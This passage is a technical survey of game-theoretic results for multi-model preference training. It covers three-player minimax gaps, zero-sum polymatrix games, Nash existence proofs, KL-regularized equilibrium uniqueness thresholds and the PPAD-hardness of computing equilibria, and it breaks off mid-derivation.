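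With three players, the value a player can guarantee by committing first can be lower than the value it can get when its opponents commit first. Consider a player who answers A or B, and two opponents who each target A or B. The player gets 0 if both opponents target its answer, and 1 otherwise. If it commits first, it can guarantee 1/2 by choosing each answer with equal probability, but no more, because opponents who know its policy can both target the likelier answer. If the opponents commit first, targeting A with independent probabilities a and b, the player earns 1 − ab from A and 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) from B. The products ab and (1 − a)(1 − b) cannot both exceed 1/4, so the player can always get at least 3/4 by choosing the better answer. *Approximability and Parameterized Complexity of Minmax Values* (Hansen, Hansen and colleagues, 2008) derives these two values for a class of games that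 includes this one.

The gap comes from the opponents' inability to coordinate. When they randomize separately, they often target different answers and the attack fails. If they could toss a shared coin and both target the answer it selects, they would hold the player to 1/2 and the two values would agree. The lecture notes *Correlated strategies and team coordination* (Farina, 2021) analyze the same game from the opponents' side and explain the gap in general. The payoff is linear in the opponents' joint distribution, so the minimax theorem applies if they may choose any joint distribution. Independent randomization restricts them to products of separate distributions, which do not form a convex set. The opponents don't need to communicate during play, since a plan or random signal agreed beforehand is enough.

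The min-max value is also much harder to calculate with three players. Hansen and colleagues show that finding the security value is still a two-player problem, because the player can treat its opponents as a single adversary. But even approximating the min-max value to within a small error is NP-hard, and the exact value can be irrational when every payoff is 0 or 1, as in one of their examples, where it is (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.38.

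### Strictly competitive games

A two-player game is *strictly competitive* if, whenever one or both players change their policies, either both expected payoffs stay the same or one rises and the other falls. The joint-answer game is not strictly competitive, because both models gain when they move from a mismatch to a match. The definition does not require the payoffs to sum to zero.

It doesn't. Aumann had asserted in 1987 that strictly competitive games are zero-sum games in different units, and in 2009 Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, in *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games*, supplied what they believed was the first proof. For finite games, they show that strict competition holds exactly when

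u₂ = −αu₁ + β for some α > 0 and some β

All five consequences of the minimax theorem carry over when a game differs from a zero-sum game only by a change of payoff units, because such a change does not change any best response. In such a game, if u₁ is constant, u₂ must be constant as well. Each player has its own value, and the two values are related by the same formula as the payoffs.

One of their two proofs compares u₁ with −u₂, both of which rise when model 1 gains at model 2's expense. The proof rescales each function so that its lowest payoff is 0 and its highest is 1. Strict competition implies that the two functions reach these extremes at the same pairs of responses. Suppose they differ somewhere, and take the pair where the difference is greatest. Let the players shift probability gradually from a pair where both functions equal 0 to a pair where both equal 1. At some point, the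 rescaled u₁ has the same value as at the pair of greatest difference. By strict competition, the rescaled −u₂ must also equal its own value at that pair, so the difference at this mixture is just as large. But the difference at a mixture is an average over pairs of responses, and this average gives positive weight to a pair where the difference is zero. The difference at the mixture must therefore be smaller than the greatest difference, which is a contradiction.

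The proof requires the game to be strictly competitive even when policies are randomized, meaning that whatever is better for one model is worse for the other. Suppose that when the judge prefers model 1's response with probability t, model 1 earns t and model 2 earns 1 − t². This game meets the condition for single responses but not for randomized policies. If model 1 gives a response that wins half the time, the models earn 0.5 and 0.75. If it instead randomizes evenly between two responses that win 10 and 80 percent of the time, they earn 0.45 and 0.675 on average, so both models prefer the single response.

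*Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum* (Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser, 2024) extends the theorem to any convex sets of policies, as long as each payoff is linear in each player's policy. The proof is short because it relies on a 1978 theorem by Fishburn and Roberts, which implies that a ranking of policy pairs determines such a payoff function up to a positive rescaling and an added constant. In a strictly competitive game, −u₁ and u₂ rank all pairs identically, so they differ only by a rescaling and a constant. The result does not cover payoffs with KL penalties, because the penalties are not linear.

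Few preference games are strictly competitive. If two models are each penalized for the length of their own answers, both can raise their payoffs by writing shorter answers, so their game is not strictly competitive, even though it has a zero-sum equivalent. Strictly competitive games are a subclass of the strategically zero-sum games described in the previous section (*On Last-Iterate Convergence Beyond Zero-Sum Games*, 2022).

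### Zero-sum polymatrix games

A more substantial extension allows any number of players. In a *polymatrix game*, each player plays two-player games with some or all of the others, uses the same policy in all of them, and receives the sum of its payoffs. The game is zero-sum if the payoffs of all players always add to zero. For example, several models might answer the same prompt while a judge compares every pair of answers. Each model's payoff is its win rate minus one half, summed over its opponents. The game is still zero-sum if different pairs have different judges, as long as the same judge scores both models in a pair.

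Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2009), in *On a Network Generalization of the Minmax Theorem*, proved that equilibria are easy to compute when every pair plays a zero-sum game. Cai, Candogan and colleagues (2016), in *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games*, give a simpler proof that requires only the overall total to be zero. The equilibria are the solutions of a linear program:

minimize w₁ + … + wₙ, subject to wᵢ ≥ uᵢ(y, π₋ᵢ) for every player i and every response y

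At a solution, wᵢ is the most that player i could earn against the others' policies. Since the current payoffs add to zero, the sum of the wᵢ is the Nash gap. The program is linear because the pairwise structure makes each uᵢ(y, π₋ᵢ) linear in the other players' policies. In other games with three or more players, uᵢ(y, π₋ᵢ) generally involves products of the other players' probabilities.

It remains to show that the gap can reach zero. Nash's general existence theorem implies this, but Cai and colleagues also prove it from the duality of linear programming. Their second argument can be put as a game between two representatives who each choose a policy for every player. Let

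F(σ, π) = sum over i of uᵢ(σᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

where one representative picks σ to maximize F and the other picks π to minimize it. F is linear in each choice, so the minimax theorem applies. Whoever moves second can copy the other's choice, and F(π, π) is zero because the payoffs add to zero. The value of the game is therefore zero, and some π holds F to at most zero whatever σ is. No player can gain by leaving that π, which makes it an equilibrium. The argument also works when each player pays a KL penalty for its own policy. We subtract the penalties of σ from F and add those of π, which leaves F(π, π) at zero, and use Sion's theorem in place of von Neumann's.

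Not everything carries over, as this comparison shows:

| Property | Strictly competitive | Zero-sum polymatrix | Joint-answer game |
|---|---|---|---|
| An equilibrium exists | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A player earns the same in every equilibrium | Yes | Not always | No |
| Policies from different equilibria can be combined | Yes | Not always | No |
| Equilibrium policies are safest policies | Yes | Not always | No |
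| The set of equilibria is convex | Yes | Yes | No |
| Averages of no-regret play approach equilibrium | Yes | Yes | Not always |

Cai and colleagues show the failures with small examples. In one, players a, b and c each show heads or tails, but a can only show heads. Player a wins a point from b if their choices match and loses one if they differ, and b plays c under the same rule. If c shows heads, b earns zero whatever it does, because anything it wins from one neighbor it loses to the other. If b then shows tails, the payoffs of a, b and c are −1, 0 and 1. If b randomizes evenly, all three earn zero. Both outcomes are equilibria, so b's choice can move a point from a to c without changing b's own payoff.

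In the same example, no equilibrium contains player c's safest policy, which is to randomize evenly and guarantees zero. If c plays it, b's best reply is tails, since that beats a, and c would then do better by always showing heads.

In a second example, three players each choose heads or tails, and a gains by matching b, b by matching c, and c by matching a. All heads and all tails are both equilibria. If a plays tails while b and c play heads, c earns −2 and could get 2 by switching to tails, so this combination is not an equilibrium. Averaging the two equilibria, so that all three players randomize evenly, does give an equilibrium. In the joint-answer game, however, the average of both short and both long is not an equilibrium.

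Cai and Daskalakis (2011) note in *On Minmax Theorems for Multiplayer Games* that each player's equilibrium payoff is unique except in degenerate games, which have exact coincidences such as b's indifference. Small changes in the payoffs remove such coincidences, but the gap between a player's equilibrium payoff and the payoff it can guarantee is more robust. If we double the stakes between a and b, tails becomes b's best choice whatever c does. In the only equilibrium, c then shows heads and earns 1, although c can guarantee only zero. This gap can arise because a player's neighbors also play other games. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou describe a triangle of players in which one gains from an opponent who is focused on a more valuable game against the third.

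These problems largely disappear in the simplest preference game of this type, where every pair of models plays the same game under the same judge. Each model can guarantee itself an average payoff of at least zero by using the two-player equilibrium policy, which no opponent beats on average. Equilibrium payoffs are at least this high and add up to zero, so every model's payoff is zero in every equilibrium. If the two-player equilibrium policy is unique, all the models must use it. In equilibrium, no response can beat the average policy of a model's opponents, so that average must be the two-player equilibrium policy. This holds whichever model we leave out, which is possible only if all the policies are the same. These results are no longer guaranteed if different pairs have different judges.

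The proof that no-regret play converges is short and resembles the one for two players. Suppose each of n players has regret of at most ε per round. Because each player's payoff is a sum over pairs, each player's average payoff is within ε of the best it could earn against the others' average policies. The average payoffs add to zero, so these best payoffs add to at most nε. Their sum is the Nash gap of the average policies. Cai and Daskalakis prove this bound directly, whereas the original proof by Daskalakis and Papadimitriou relied on a fixed-point theorem.

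Payoffs in a zero-sum polymatrix game must sum to zero across all players, but not within each pair. Cai and colleagues describe a game in which evaders choose among exits and each inspector can check one exit in its own area. An inspector earns a point for each evader it catches, and an evader earns a point if nobody catches it. The overall total is always the number of evaders, but the total for one evader and one inspector depends on whether the evader chose an exit in that inspector's area. Subtracting the number of evaders from any one player's payoff makes the game zero-sum. Cai and colleagues prove that in every zero-sum polymatrix game, each pair's total is the sum of two terms, each depending on only one player's choice, as in the test for strategic equivalence. They then move these terms between pairs until every pair has a constant total, without changing any player's overall payoff.

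### Where the extension stops

With more than two players, the minimax theorem can fail even when the payoffs add to zero. Cai and Daskalakis observe that any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a player who receives minus the sum of the other payoffs. For example, we can give the joint-answer game a third player who has no choices and receives −1.5 when the halves match and −0.6 when they don't. The payoffs now add to zero, but the game has the same three equilibria and the same coordination problem. The theorem for polymatrix games does not apply, because the third player's payoff cannot be written as a sum of one term for each half.

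Pairwise payoffs are not enough either, even if each contest is strictly competitive. Suppose two judges with exactly opposite preferences compare the answers of two models. The first judge's verdict counts double for model 1, and the second judge's counts double for model 2. If model 1 wins by A under the first judge, it loses by A under the second, so its total payoff is 2A − A = A. Model 2's total is −A + 2A = A. The models therefore have identical interests, although each contest is strictly competitive. Cai and Daskalakis use this construction to prove that finding an equilibrium in polymatrix games with strictly competitive pairs is PPAD-complete, meaning as hard as finding one in an arbitrary two-player game. The stakes may therefore differ between contests, but must be the same for both players within each contest.

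Dividing the players into two opposing teams does not restore the theorem. In a *team zero-sum game*, all members of one team receive u and all members of the other receive −u, but each player chooses its policy independently. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* that finding even an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete with only two players on each side, where the four payoffs always add to zero. The problem is equally hard for larger teams when u is a sum over pairs of players. Teammates then share whatever their own pairing contributes to u, and this common interest is enough to make the problem as hard as in general games.

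## When equilibria exist and when there is only one

Nash (1950) proved in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* that every finite game has at least one Nash equilibrium, however many players it has and whether or not their payoffs add to zero. Non-zero-sum preference games therefore need no extra condition to have an equilibrium. They can have several, as the joint-answer game does, but a strong enough KL penalty can make the equilibrium unique.

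### Nash's proof

For a list of policies π = (π₁, …, πₙ), one per player, let B(π) be the set of lists in which every player's policy is a best reply to the other players' policies in π. An equilibrium is a list π that belongs to B(π), and the proof looks for such a list. B(π) has to be a set because a player can have several best replies. In the joint-answer game, for instance, every policy is a best reply for model 1 when model 2 writes short with probability 1/3.

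Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a list exists under four conditions, and a finite game meets all of them:

- The lists form a compact convex set. Each policy is a point in a simplex, the set of all probability distributions over a finite number of responses.
- B(π) is never empty, since some response always has the highest expected payoff.
- B(π) is convex. A mixture of two best replies earns as much as either of them, so it is a best reply too.
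- B has a closed graph: if a sequence of lists converges to π, and best replies to those lists converge to σ, then σ is a best reply to π. This follows from the continuity of expected payoffs.

Convexity depends on randomization. In the cycle of A, B and C, there is no equilibrium if each player must commit to a single response, because every response loses to one of the others.

A year later Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, gave a second proof that uses an ordinary continuous function and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Let gainᵢ(y) be what player i would gain by switching to response y, or zero if it would not gain. The function moves each policy to

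πᵢ′(y) = [πᵢ(y) + gainᵢ(y)] / [1 + sum over z of gainᵢ(z)]

Brouwer's theorem guarantees that the map leaves at least one list of policies unchanged. Each policy in that list gives positive probability to some response that earns no more than the policy's average, so the gain from that response is zero. If any of the policy's other gains were positive, the denominator would be above one and that response's probability would shrink. Since the list is unchanged, all the gains are zero and the list is an equilibrium.

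This version also covers self-play. If all players face the same payoff rule and use the same policy, the function changes all their policies in the same way, so Brouwer's theorem applies within the set of identical policies. Every finite symmetric game therefore has a symmetric equilibrium, whether or not its payoffs sum to zero.

The symmetric equilibrium can be worse for both models than an asymmetric one. Suppose there are two possible responses, the judge is indifferent between them, and both models score zero if they give the same response. If one model always gives the first response and the other always gives the second, each scores 0.5, and this is an equilibrium. In the symmetric equilibrium, both models choose between the responses with equal probability and score 0.25 on average. A model that trains against a copy of itself can't represent the better equilibrium, because that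 requires two different policies.

### Do language models meet the conditions?

If response length is capped, there are finitely many possible responses, so Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium when policies are treated as tables of probabilities. Without a cap, an equilibrium may not exist. For example, if the judge always prefers the longer answer, either model can win almost every comparison against a fixed opponent by writing a long enough answer. At an equilibrium, both models would have to win almost every comparison, which is impossible.

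Debreu, Glicksberg and Fan generalized Nash's result in 1952. They proved that an equilibrium exists when each player chooses from a compact convex set, the payoffs are continuous, and each player's payoff is quasi-concave in its own choice. Quasi-concavity keeps the set of best replies convex, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. In *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem* (1952), Glicksberg extended Kakutani's theorem to infinite-dimensional spaces and noted that an equilibrium still exists if a player is restricted to a closed convex subset of its randomized policies.

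The policies that a neural network can reach by changing its weights need not form a convex set. Averaging the output probabilities of two networks gives a valid policy, but there may be no setting of the weights that produces it. A toy example shows how this can destroy the equilibrium. Let A always beat B, B always beat C and C always beat A, with identical answers counting as half a win. Suppose the network has a single weight, an angle θ, and gives A, B and C with probabilities

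1/3 + 0.3 cos θ, 1/3 + 0.3 cos(θ − 120°), 1/3 + 0.3 cos(θ − 240°)

The network's policies lie on a circle around the uniform policy. The uniform policy is the equilibrium of the full game, but the network can't reach it. A policy at angle θ has a win rate of 1/2 + 0.117 sin(φ − θ) against an opponent at angle φ, so the best angle is always 90 degrees below the opponent's. Two models can't both be 90 degrees below each other, so no equilibrium exists among these policies, even though the payoffs are continuous and the set of policies is compact.

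Glicksberg's theorem also guarantees an equilibrium when players can randomize over a compact set of pure choices. If both developers draw θ at random for each response, every angle wins half the time. For a real model, this would mean keeping many versions and sampling among them. Large networks are much more flexible than this one, so they may come close to an equilibrium of the full game, but the existence theorems don't establish that.

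### The regularized equilibrium as a fixed point

Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization*, set up the regularized game for any number of players. Player i has its own reference policy μᵢ and maximizes

Uᵢ(π₁, …, πₙ) − τ · KL(πᵢ, μᵢ)

To find the best reply, hold the other policies fixed, write uᵢ(y) for the expected payoff of response y against them, and define

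bᵢ(y) = μᵢ(y) · exp(uᵢ(y)/τ) / Zᵢ

where Zᵢ makes the probabilities add to one. Solving this for uᵢ(y) and substituting it into the objective turns the objective into

τ · log Zᵢ − τ · KL(πᵢ, bᵢ)

The player controls only the second term, which is highest when πᵢ = bᵢ. There is exactly one best reply, and an equilibrium is a list of policies that satisfies

πᵢ(y) ∝ μᵢ(y) · exp(uᵢ(y)/τ) for every player i

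This is the RLHF solution from the first section, with the fixed reward replaced by the payoff against the other players. The right-hand side changes continuously with their policies, so an equilibrium exists by Brouwer's theorem. The penalty also makes the length cap unnecessary. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a best reply keeps the probability of each response within a factor of exp(1/τ) of its probability under the reference policy. Policies within those limits form a compact convex set even when there are infinitely many responses, so Glicksberg's theorem applies.

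The formula also determines probabilities that the original game does not. For example, two paraphrases that always earn the same payoff keep the relative frequencies they have in the reference model. Every response that the reference model can give has a nonzero probability, which suits networks with a softmax output, whose probabilities can approach zero but never reach it.

Economists studied this equilibrium long before it was used to train language models. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) uses it to model people who make mistakes. In a *quantal response equilibrium*, players choose better actions more often but not always, and they expect the same of everyone else. With the standard logit model of errors, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(uᵢ(y)/τ), which is the formula above with a uniform reference. Any other reference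 amounts to giving each response y an extra payoff of τ · log μᵢ(y). τ can therefore represent either the size of the players' errors or the strength of the developer's penalty. McKelvey and Palfrey show that these equilibria approach Nash equilibria of the original game as the errors vanish.

### Why zero-sum games are different

Munos and colleagues proved that their regularized game has a unique equilibrium, and the same holds for every two-player zero-sum game regularized with any τ above zero. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) states the result for entropy penalties. The proof uses the facts that equilibrium policies of a zero-sum game are interchangeable and that the penalty allows only one best reply to each opposing policy. If (π₁, π₂) and (σ₁, σ₂) are both equilibria, then (σ₁, π₂) is also an equilibrium. Both π₁ and σ₁ are therefore best replies to π₂, so they are the same policy.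 The same reasoning applies to the second player.

Any strictly convex penalty makes best replies unique, so the argument does not depend on using KL. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies preference games with a broad class of such penalties. The argument also covers games that are strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game once the penalties are included. It fails when equilibria are not interchangeable, as in the following *agreement game*.

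Two models each give one of two responses. Both earn 1 if they agree and 0 if they don't, and both have a uniform reference. Let p and q be the probabilities with which they give the first response. For model 1, the first response earns q and the second earns 1 − q, so the fixed-point equations are

p = 1 / [1 + exp(−(2q − 1)/τ)]

q = 1 / [1 + exp(−(2p − 1)/τ)]

Each right-hand side increases with the other model's probability. If p were larger than q, the second equation would make q larger than p, so every equilibrium has p = q. One solution is always p = q = 1/2, where the right-hand side has slope 1/(2τ). If τ is below 0.5, this slope is above one and the curve also crosses the diagonal once on each side of 1/2.

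| τ | Probability of the first response at equilibrium | Highest agreement rate at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.979, 0.5 or 0.021 | 0.96 |
| 0.4 | 0.855, 0.5 or 0.145 | 0.75 |
| 0.45 | 0.763, 0.5 or 0.237 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 or more | 0.5 | 0.50 |

Each model's payoff is strictly concave in its own policy at every τ in the table, so concavity for each player separately does not guarantee a unique equilibrium. We can see why from the game's *potential*, a function that changes by exactly as much as the payoff of any player who deviates alone. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Methods for Potential Games* (2022) studies games that have one. For the agreement game, the potential is the agreement rate plus τ times the entropy of each policy. It is concave if we vary p or q alone, but if we vary both, it has two peaks with a saddle between them when τ is below 0.5.

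Some equilibria disappear at a much smaller penalty. One of Nash's 1951 examples gives both players a payoff of 1 if both choose *a*, and 0 otherwise. Both choosing *b* is an equilibrium because switching alone doesn't change a player's payoff. With a uniform reference, any τ above zero eliminates this equilibrium, because the other player might then choose *a*, which makes *a* strictly better. The outer equilibria of the agreement game survive a small penalty because a model that switches alone gets a lower payoff.

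### Rosen's condition

A game is *concave* if each player chooses from a compact convex set and each player's payoff is continuous, and concave in that player's own choice. Regularized preference games are concave for every τ. Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, proved that every concave game has an equilibrium and found a stronger condition under which it has only one.

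Let vᵢ(π) be the gradient of player i's payoff with respect to its own policy. The game is *diagonally strictly concave* if there are positive weights rᵢ such that, for every two different lists π and π′,

sum over i of rᵢ · [vᵢ(π) − vᵢ(π′)] · (πᵢ − πᵢ′) < 0

With one player, this condition just means that the slope of a strictly concave function falls as we move along it. With several players, each player's slope also depends on what the others do, so the fall in slope from each player's own concavity must outweigh any tendency of the players' moves to raise one another's slopes.

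Rosen's condition allows at most one equilibrium. If π and π′ were two different equilibria, then at π no player could gain by moving from πᵢ toward πᵢ′, so vᵢ(π) · (πᵢ′ − πᵢ) ≤ 0. Similarly, at π′ we would have vᵢ(π′) · (πᵢ − πᵢ′) ≤ 0. Multiplying both inequalities by rᵢ and adding them over all players would make Rosen's sum at least zero, which contradicts the condition.

A game is *monotone* if the sum with equal weights is never positive, and *strongly monotone* if that sum is at most −m times the squared distance between the lists, for some m > 0. *Multi-agent learning under uncertainty* (2025) treats Rosen's condition as the weighted variant and notes that a strongly monotone concave game on a compact set has exactly one equilibrium. Many proofs that training converges assume monotonicity.

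Without penalties, Rosen's sum is zero in every two-player zero-sum game, because the two players' terms cancel. A KL penalty with any τ above zero makes the sum negative, which leaves a single equilibrium. The same holds for zero-sum polymatrix games, where the sum without penalties is also zero. In the three-player games of the previous section, an arbitrarily small penalty would reduce the several equilibria to one.

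For smooth games there is a test based on derivatives. *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* (2025) proves that strong monotonicity is equivalent to a bound on the symmetric part of the matrix of derivatives of the players' gradients. In the agreement game, in terms of p and q, this matrix is

| | Change in p | Change in q |
|---|---|---|
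| Model 1's slope | −τ/[p(1 − p)] | 2 |
| Model 2's slope | 2 | −τ/[q(1 − q)] |

The diagonal entries are never above −4τ, since p(1 − p) is at most 1/4. The matrix is therefore negative definite for all p and q when 4τ > 2, which again gives the threshold of 0.5.

### How large must tau be?

Rosen's condition leads to a bound for any two-player game with penalties of equal strength. Let S(y, y′) be the players' total payoff before penalties. Let D be the largest difference between S(y, y′) + S(z, z′) and S(y, z′) + S(z, y′) for any responses, so that D is zero when the game passes the earlier test for strategic equivalence. Then

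τ ≥ D/8, with τ > 0, guarantees a single equilibrium

To derive this, write d₁ = π₁ − π₁′ and d₂ = π₂ − π₂′, and let |d| be the sum of the absolute values of d's entries. Rosen's sum with equal weights has two parts.

1. The payoffs contribute the sum of d₁(y) · S(y, y′) · d₂(y′) over all pairs of responses. The positive and negative entries of d₁ each have a total size of |d₁|/2, and the same goes for d₂. The contribution is therefore |d₁||d₂|/4 times an average of the differences that D bounds. It is at most D|d₁||d₂|/4, and so at most D(|d₁|² + |d₂|²)/8.
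2. For each player, the penalty contributes −τ · [KL(πᵢ, πᵢ′) + KL(πᵢ′, πᵢ)]. Pinsker's inequality says that each KL term is at least |dᵢ|²/2, with equality only if the policies are the same. The penalties together therefore contribute less than −τ(|d₁|² + |d₂|²) whenever the two lists differ.

If τ is at least D/8, the second part outweighs the first.

In the agreement game the total is 2 or 0, so D = 4 and the bound is 0.5, exactly the true threshold. No two-player game with payoffs between 0 and 1 can have a larger D, so τ = 0.5 is enough for all of them. If ties pay nobody and a win pays 1, the total never exceeds 1 and τ = 0.25 suffices. With separate judges, D measures how much their disagreement departs from a simple difference in scores. If their probabilities never differ by more than 0.1, D is at most 0.4 and τ = 0.05 suffices. (Published claims of uniqueness for attacker and defender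 models need checking against this kind of condition.)

If the players have different penalty weights, the same derivation works with √(τ₁τ₂) in place of τ, given suitable weights in Rosen's sum. With equal weights in front of the payoffs, the condition is √(τ₁τ₂) ≥ D/8, so a heavy penalty on one model can make up for a light one on the other. This condition is again the exact threshold in the agreement game.

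These bounds don't depend on the number of possible responses, an important property for language models. By contrast, in *Linear Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient in Games with Entropy Regularization*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove that a standard learning method converges in any game with payoffs between 0 and 1 if τ is more than twice the total number of actions. This threshold is 24 in their experiment with three players who have three, four and five actions. For responses of only ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, it would be about 10⁴⁷ per player.

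*DICE* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a method for coordinating several language models, uses a uniqueness condition that covers many players and repeated interaction. The equilibrium is unique if the smallest entropy weight exceeds a constant L, which measures how strongly the players' gradients reinforce each other. Zero-sum games have L = 0. The paper describes L = 0 as the fully cooperative case, but the agreement game is fully cooperative and has L = 1/2.

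Xie and colleagues estimated the margin between the entropy weight and L in a text version of the cooperative card game Hanabi. The two language models stayed frozen, and training changed only a small added component that chose actions and decoding settings. The margin became positive after about 20 iterations and settled near 0.074. This supports uniqueness but doesn't prove it, because L is a worst case over all pairs of policies and the running estimate covers only the pairs that training visits. Computing L for their larger reasoning and planning tasks would have taken too much computation, so they tracked how far the models drifted instead, and they state that this does not certify uniqueness.

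Risk aversion can also make the equilibrium unique. *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion* (2026) considers two players who each guard against errors in their forecast of the other, and models this by adding an imaginary adversary for each player. Each player has a regularization weight and a risk-aversion weight. For certain penalties, the resulting four-player game has a single equilibrium if the product of these four weights exceeds 1/16. The condition doesn't depend on the payoffs, but the players pursue a more cautious objective than their expected payoff.

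### The price of uniqueness

A larger τ keeps each model closer to its reference. With payoffs between 0 and 1, a response's probability can change from its reference value by a factor of at most exp(1/τ), which is about 7.4 at τ = 0.5. A response that the reference gives once in a million attempts can then rise to at most about seven in a million, however high its payoff. At τ = 0.05 the limit is nearly 500 million, so the penalty hardly constrains the model. The penalty that guarantees a unique equilibrium therefore leaves room for learning when the game is close to zero-sum, but can prevent most useful learning when it isn't.

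In the joint-answer game from the previous section, raising τ enough to guarantee a single equilibrium lowers the models' average payoff. The game has D = 1.8, so τ = 0.225 guarantees a single equilibrium, and the true threshold is about 0.22. With uniform references and τ = 0.225, model 1 writes short 58 percent of the time and model 2 42 percent. Their halves match slightly less than half the time, and each earns about 0.52 before penalties. In either of the original pure equilibria, they would earn 0.75 on average. Xie and colleagues found the same pattern in a game that pays both players 1 for agreeing on one response, 0.7 for agreeing on the other and nothing for a mismatch. The number of equilibria fell from three to one at τ of about 0.26, and the players' total payoff declined as τ rose.

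Regularization also involves a trade-off in zero-sum games, although they need no minimum τ. In *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) point out that stronger regularization speeds up their learning method but moves the equilibrium further from that of the original preference game.

A slight preference shared by both reference models can help coordinate the trained models and lower the τ needed for a unique equilibrium. Suppose both references in the agreement game give the first response 60 percent of the time instead of 50. The equilibrium is then unique once τ exceeds about 0.34. At τ = 0.35, both trained models give the first response 95 percent of the time and agree in 91 percent of cases, whereas uniform references would leave three equilibria at that τ.

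The reference can also coordinate the models on the response with the lower payoff. McKelvey and Palfrey show that letting the errors shrink to zero selects a single Nash equilibrium in almost all games. One can find this equilibrium by starting at a large τ, where the equilibrium is unique and close to the reference, and following it as τ falls. In the game with payoffs of 1 and 0.7, a uniform reference leads to the response with a payoff of 1. If both references give the other response 80 percent of the time, the path leads to that response, and both players get 0.7.

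## Correlated equilibria and the cost of computing Nash equilibria

Nash's theorem guarantees that every finite game has an equilibrium, but its proof gives no fast way to find one. Linear programming finds one quickly in two-player zero-sum games and zero-sum polymatrix games. Nobody knows a method that is fast for all non-zero-sum games, and there is good evidence that none exists. Correlated equilibria, in which players coordinate through a random signal, are much easier to compute.

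### What PPAD-completeness means

The relevant complexity class for finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD, which *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (Goldberg, 2011) describes as the problems whose solutions must exist because of a specific combinatorial principle. Computer scientists often show that a problem is hard by proving it NP-complete, but *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains that this doesn't work here because NP consists of yes-or-no questions, and the answer to "does this game have a Nash equilibrium?" is always yes.

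The principle concerns points joined by arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and at most one out of it. The points then form paths and cycles. One point where a path starts is known. That path must end at another point, and the task is to find any endpoint other than the known one. Two short programs compute the arrows into and out of any point, so the description is small even if there are exponentially many points. Following the path always works, but it can take exponentially many steps. PPAD contains every search problem that reduces to this one, and a PPAD-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class.

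Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved in 2006 that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete for four players. Two independent proofs soon extended the result to three players, and *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) extended it to two. With three or more players, the equilibrium probabilities can be irrational, so the early results concerned approximate equilibria with exponentially small errors. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) describes later work that extended these results to errors that shrink only as an inverse power of the number of actions.

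These results apply to preference games with separate judges. If two models answer in different roles, such as attacker and defender, and each has its own judge, the two payoff tables can contain any values. Finding an exact equilibrium is PPAD-complete even in symmetric two-player games whose payoffs are all 0 or 1. Self-play can produce any such game if each model's payoff comes from a separate call to an order-biased judge. However, PPAD-completeness describes the worst case, and a particular game may be easy to solve.

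### Approximate equilibria

In an ε-approximate equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by deviating alone. Let N be the number of responses available to each player, and let payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

| Game | Error ε | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Two players, zero-sum | None | Polynomial time |
| Two players | A small power of 1/N | PPAD-complete |
| Two players | A small constant | About N to the power log N, and probably no faster |
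| Two players | About 0.31 | Polynomial time |
| A large enough fixed number of players | Any constant below 1 | Probably no polynomial-time method |
| Many players, each with two actions and at most three pairwise games | Any constant below 1/12 | PPAD-hard |

An error of 0.31 is too large to be useful in the joint-answer game. If model 1 always writes short and model 2 always writes long, their halves always clash, but each model would gain only 0.3 by switching alone, so this outcome counts as an approximate equilibrium at that error.

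Lipton, Markakis and Mehta's method for small constant errors relies on a sampling argument. Suppose we draw some responses from each policy in an exact equilibrium and replace each policy with a uniform choice from its sample. A sample of order (log N)/ε² is enough to estimate the payoffs of all N responses to within ε at once. There is therefore an approximate equilibrium that uses few responses, and an exhaustive search can find one in time N^O((log N)/ε²). For language models, log N is proportional to the maximum length in tokens, so a modest number of responses per prompt would suffice, but searching for them is still infeasible because N is so large.

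Golowich (2026), in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, shows that this search is close to the best possible even as ε shrinks. The proof rests on two conjectures:

- *ETH for PPAD* says that the path problem requires roughly exponential time.
- *PCP for PPAD*, as *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) describes it, says that a certain circuit problem stays PPAD-hard even if a solution may fail at a fixed fraction of the gates and have a fixed error at the others.

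OpenAI announced a proof of the second conjecture in 2026, but the first is still open. Recent preprints by OpenAI and by Anthropic's model Claude report refutations of the original exponential time hypothesis, which concerns a different problem, 3-SAT. In *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that the reported results do not directly contradict the PPAD version, which already allows savings of that size.

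Deng and colleagues also show that adding players makes even crude approximation hard. Assuming ETH for PPAD, for any fixed error below 1 there is some number of players at which no polynomial-time method can achieve that error. Polymatrix games with many players are hard even without that assumption. *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (2026) uses this result, which is due to Deligkas and colleagues and appears in the last row of the table. The linear program for polymatrix games therefore needs the zero-sum condition.

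A weak KL penalty does not remove the difficulty. At a regularized equilibrium with a uniform reference, a player who switches to a single response y pays at most τ log N in extra penalty. Since the switch can't be worthwhile after penalties,

uᵢ(y) − uᵢ(πᵢ) ≤ τ log N

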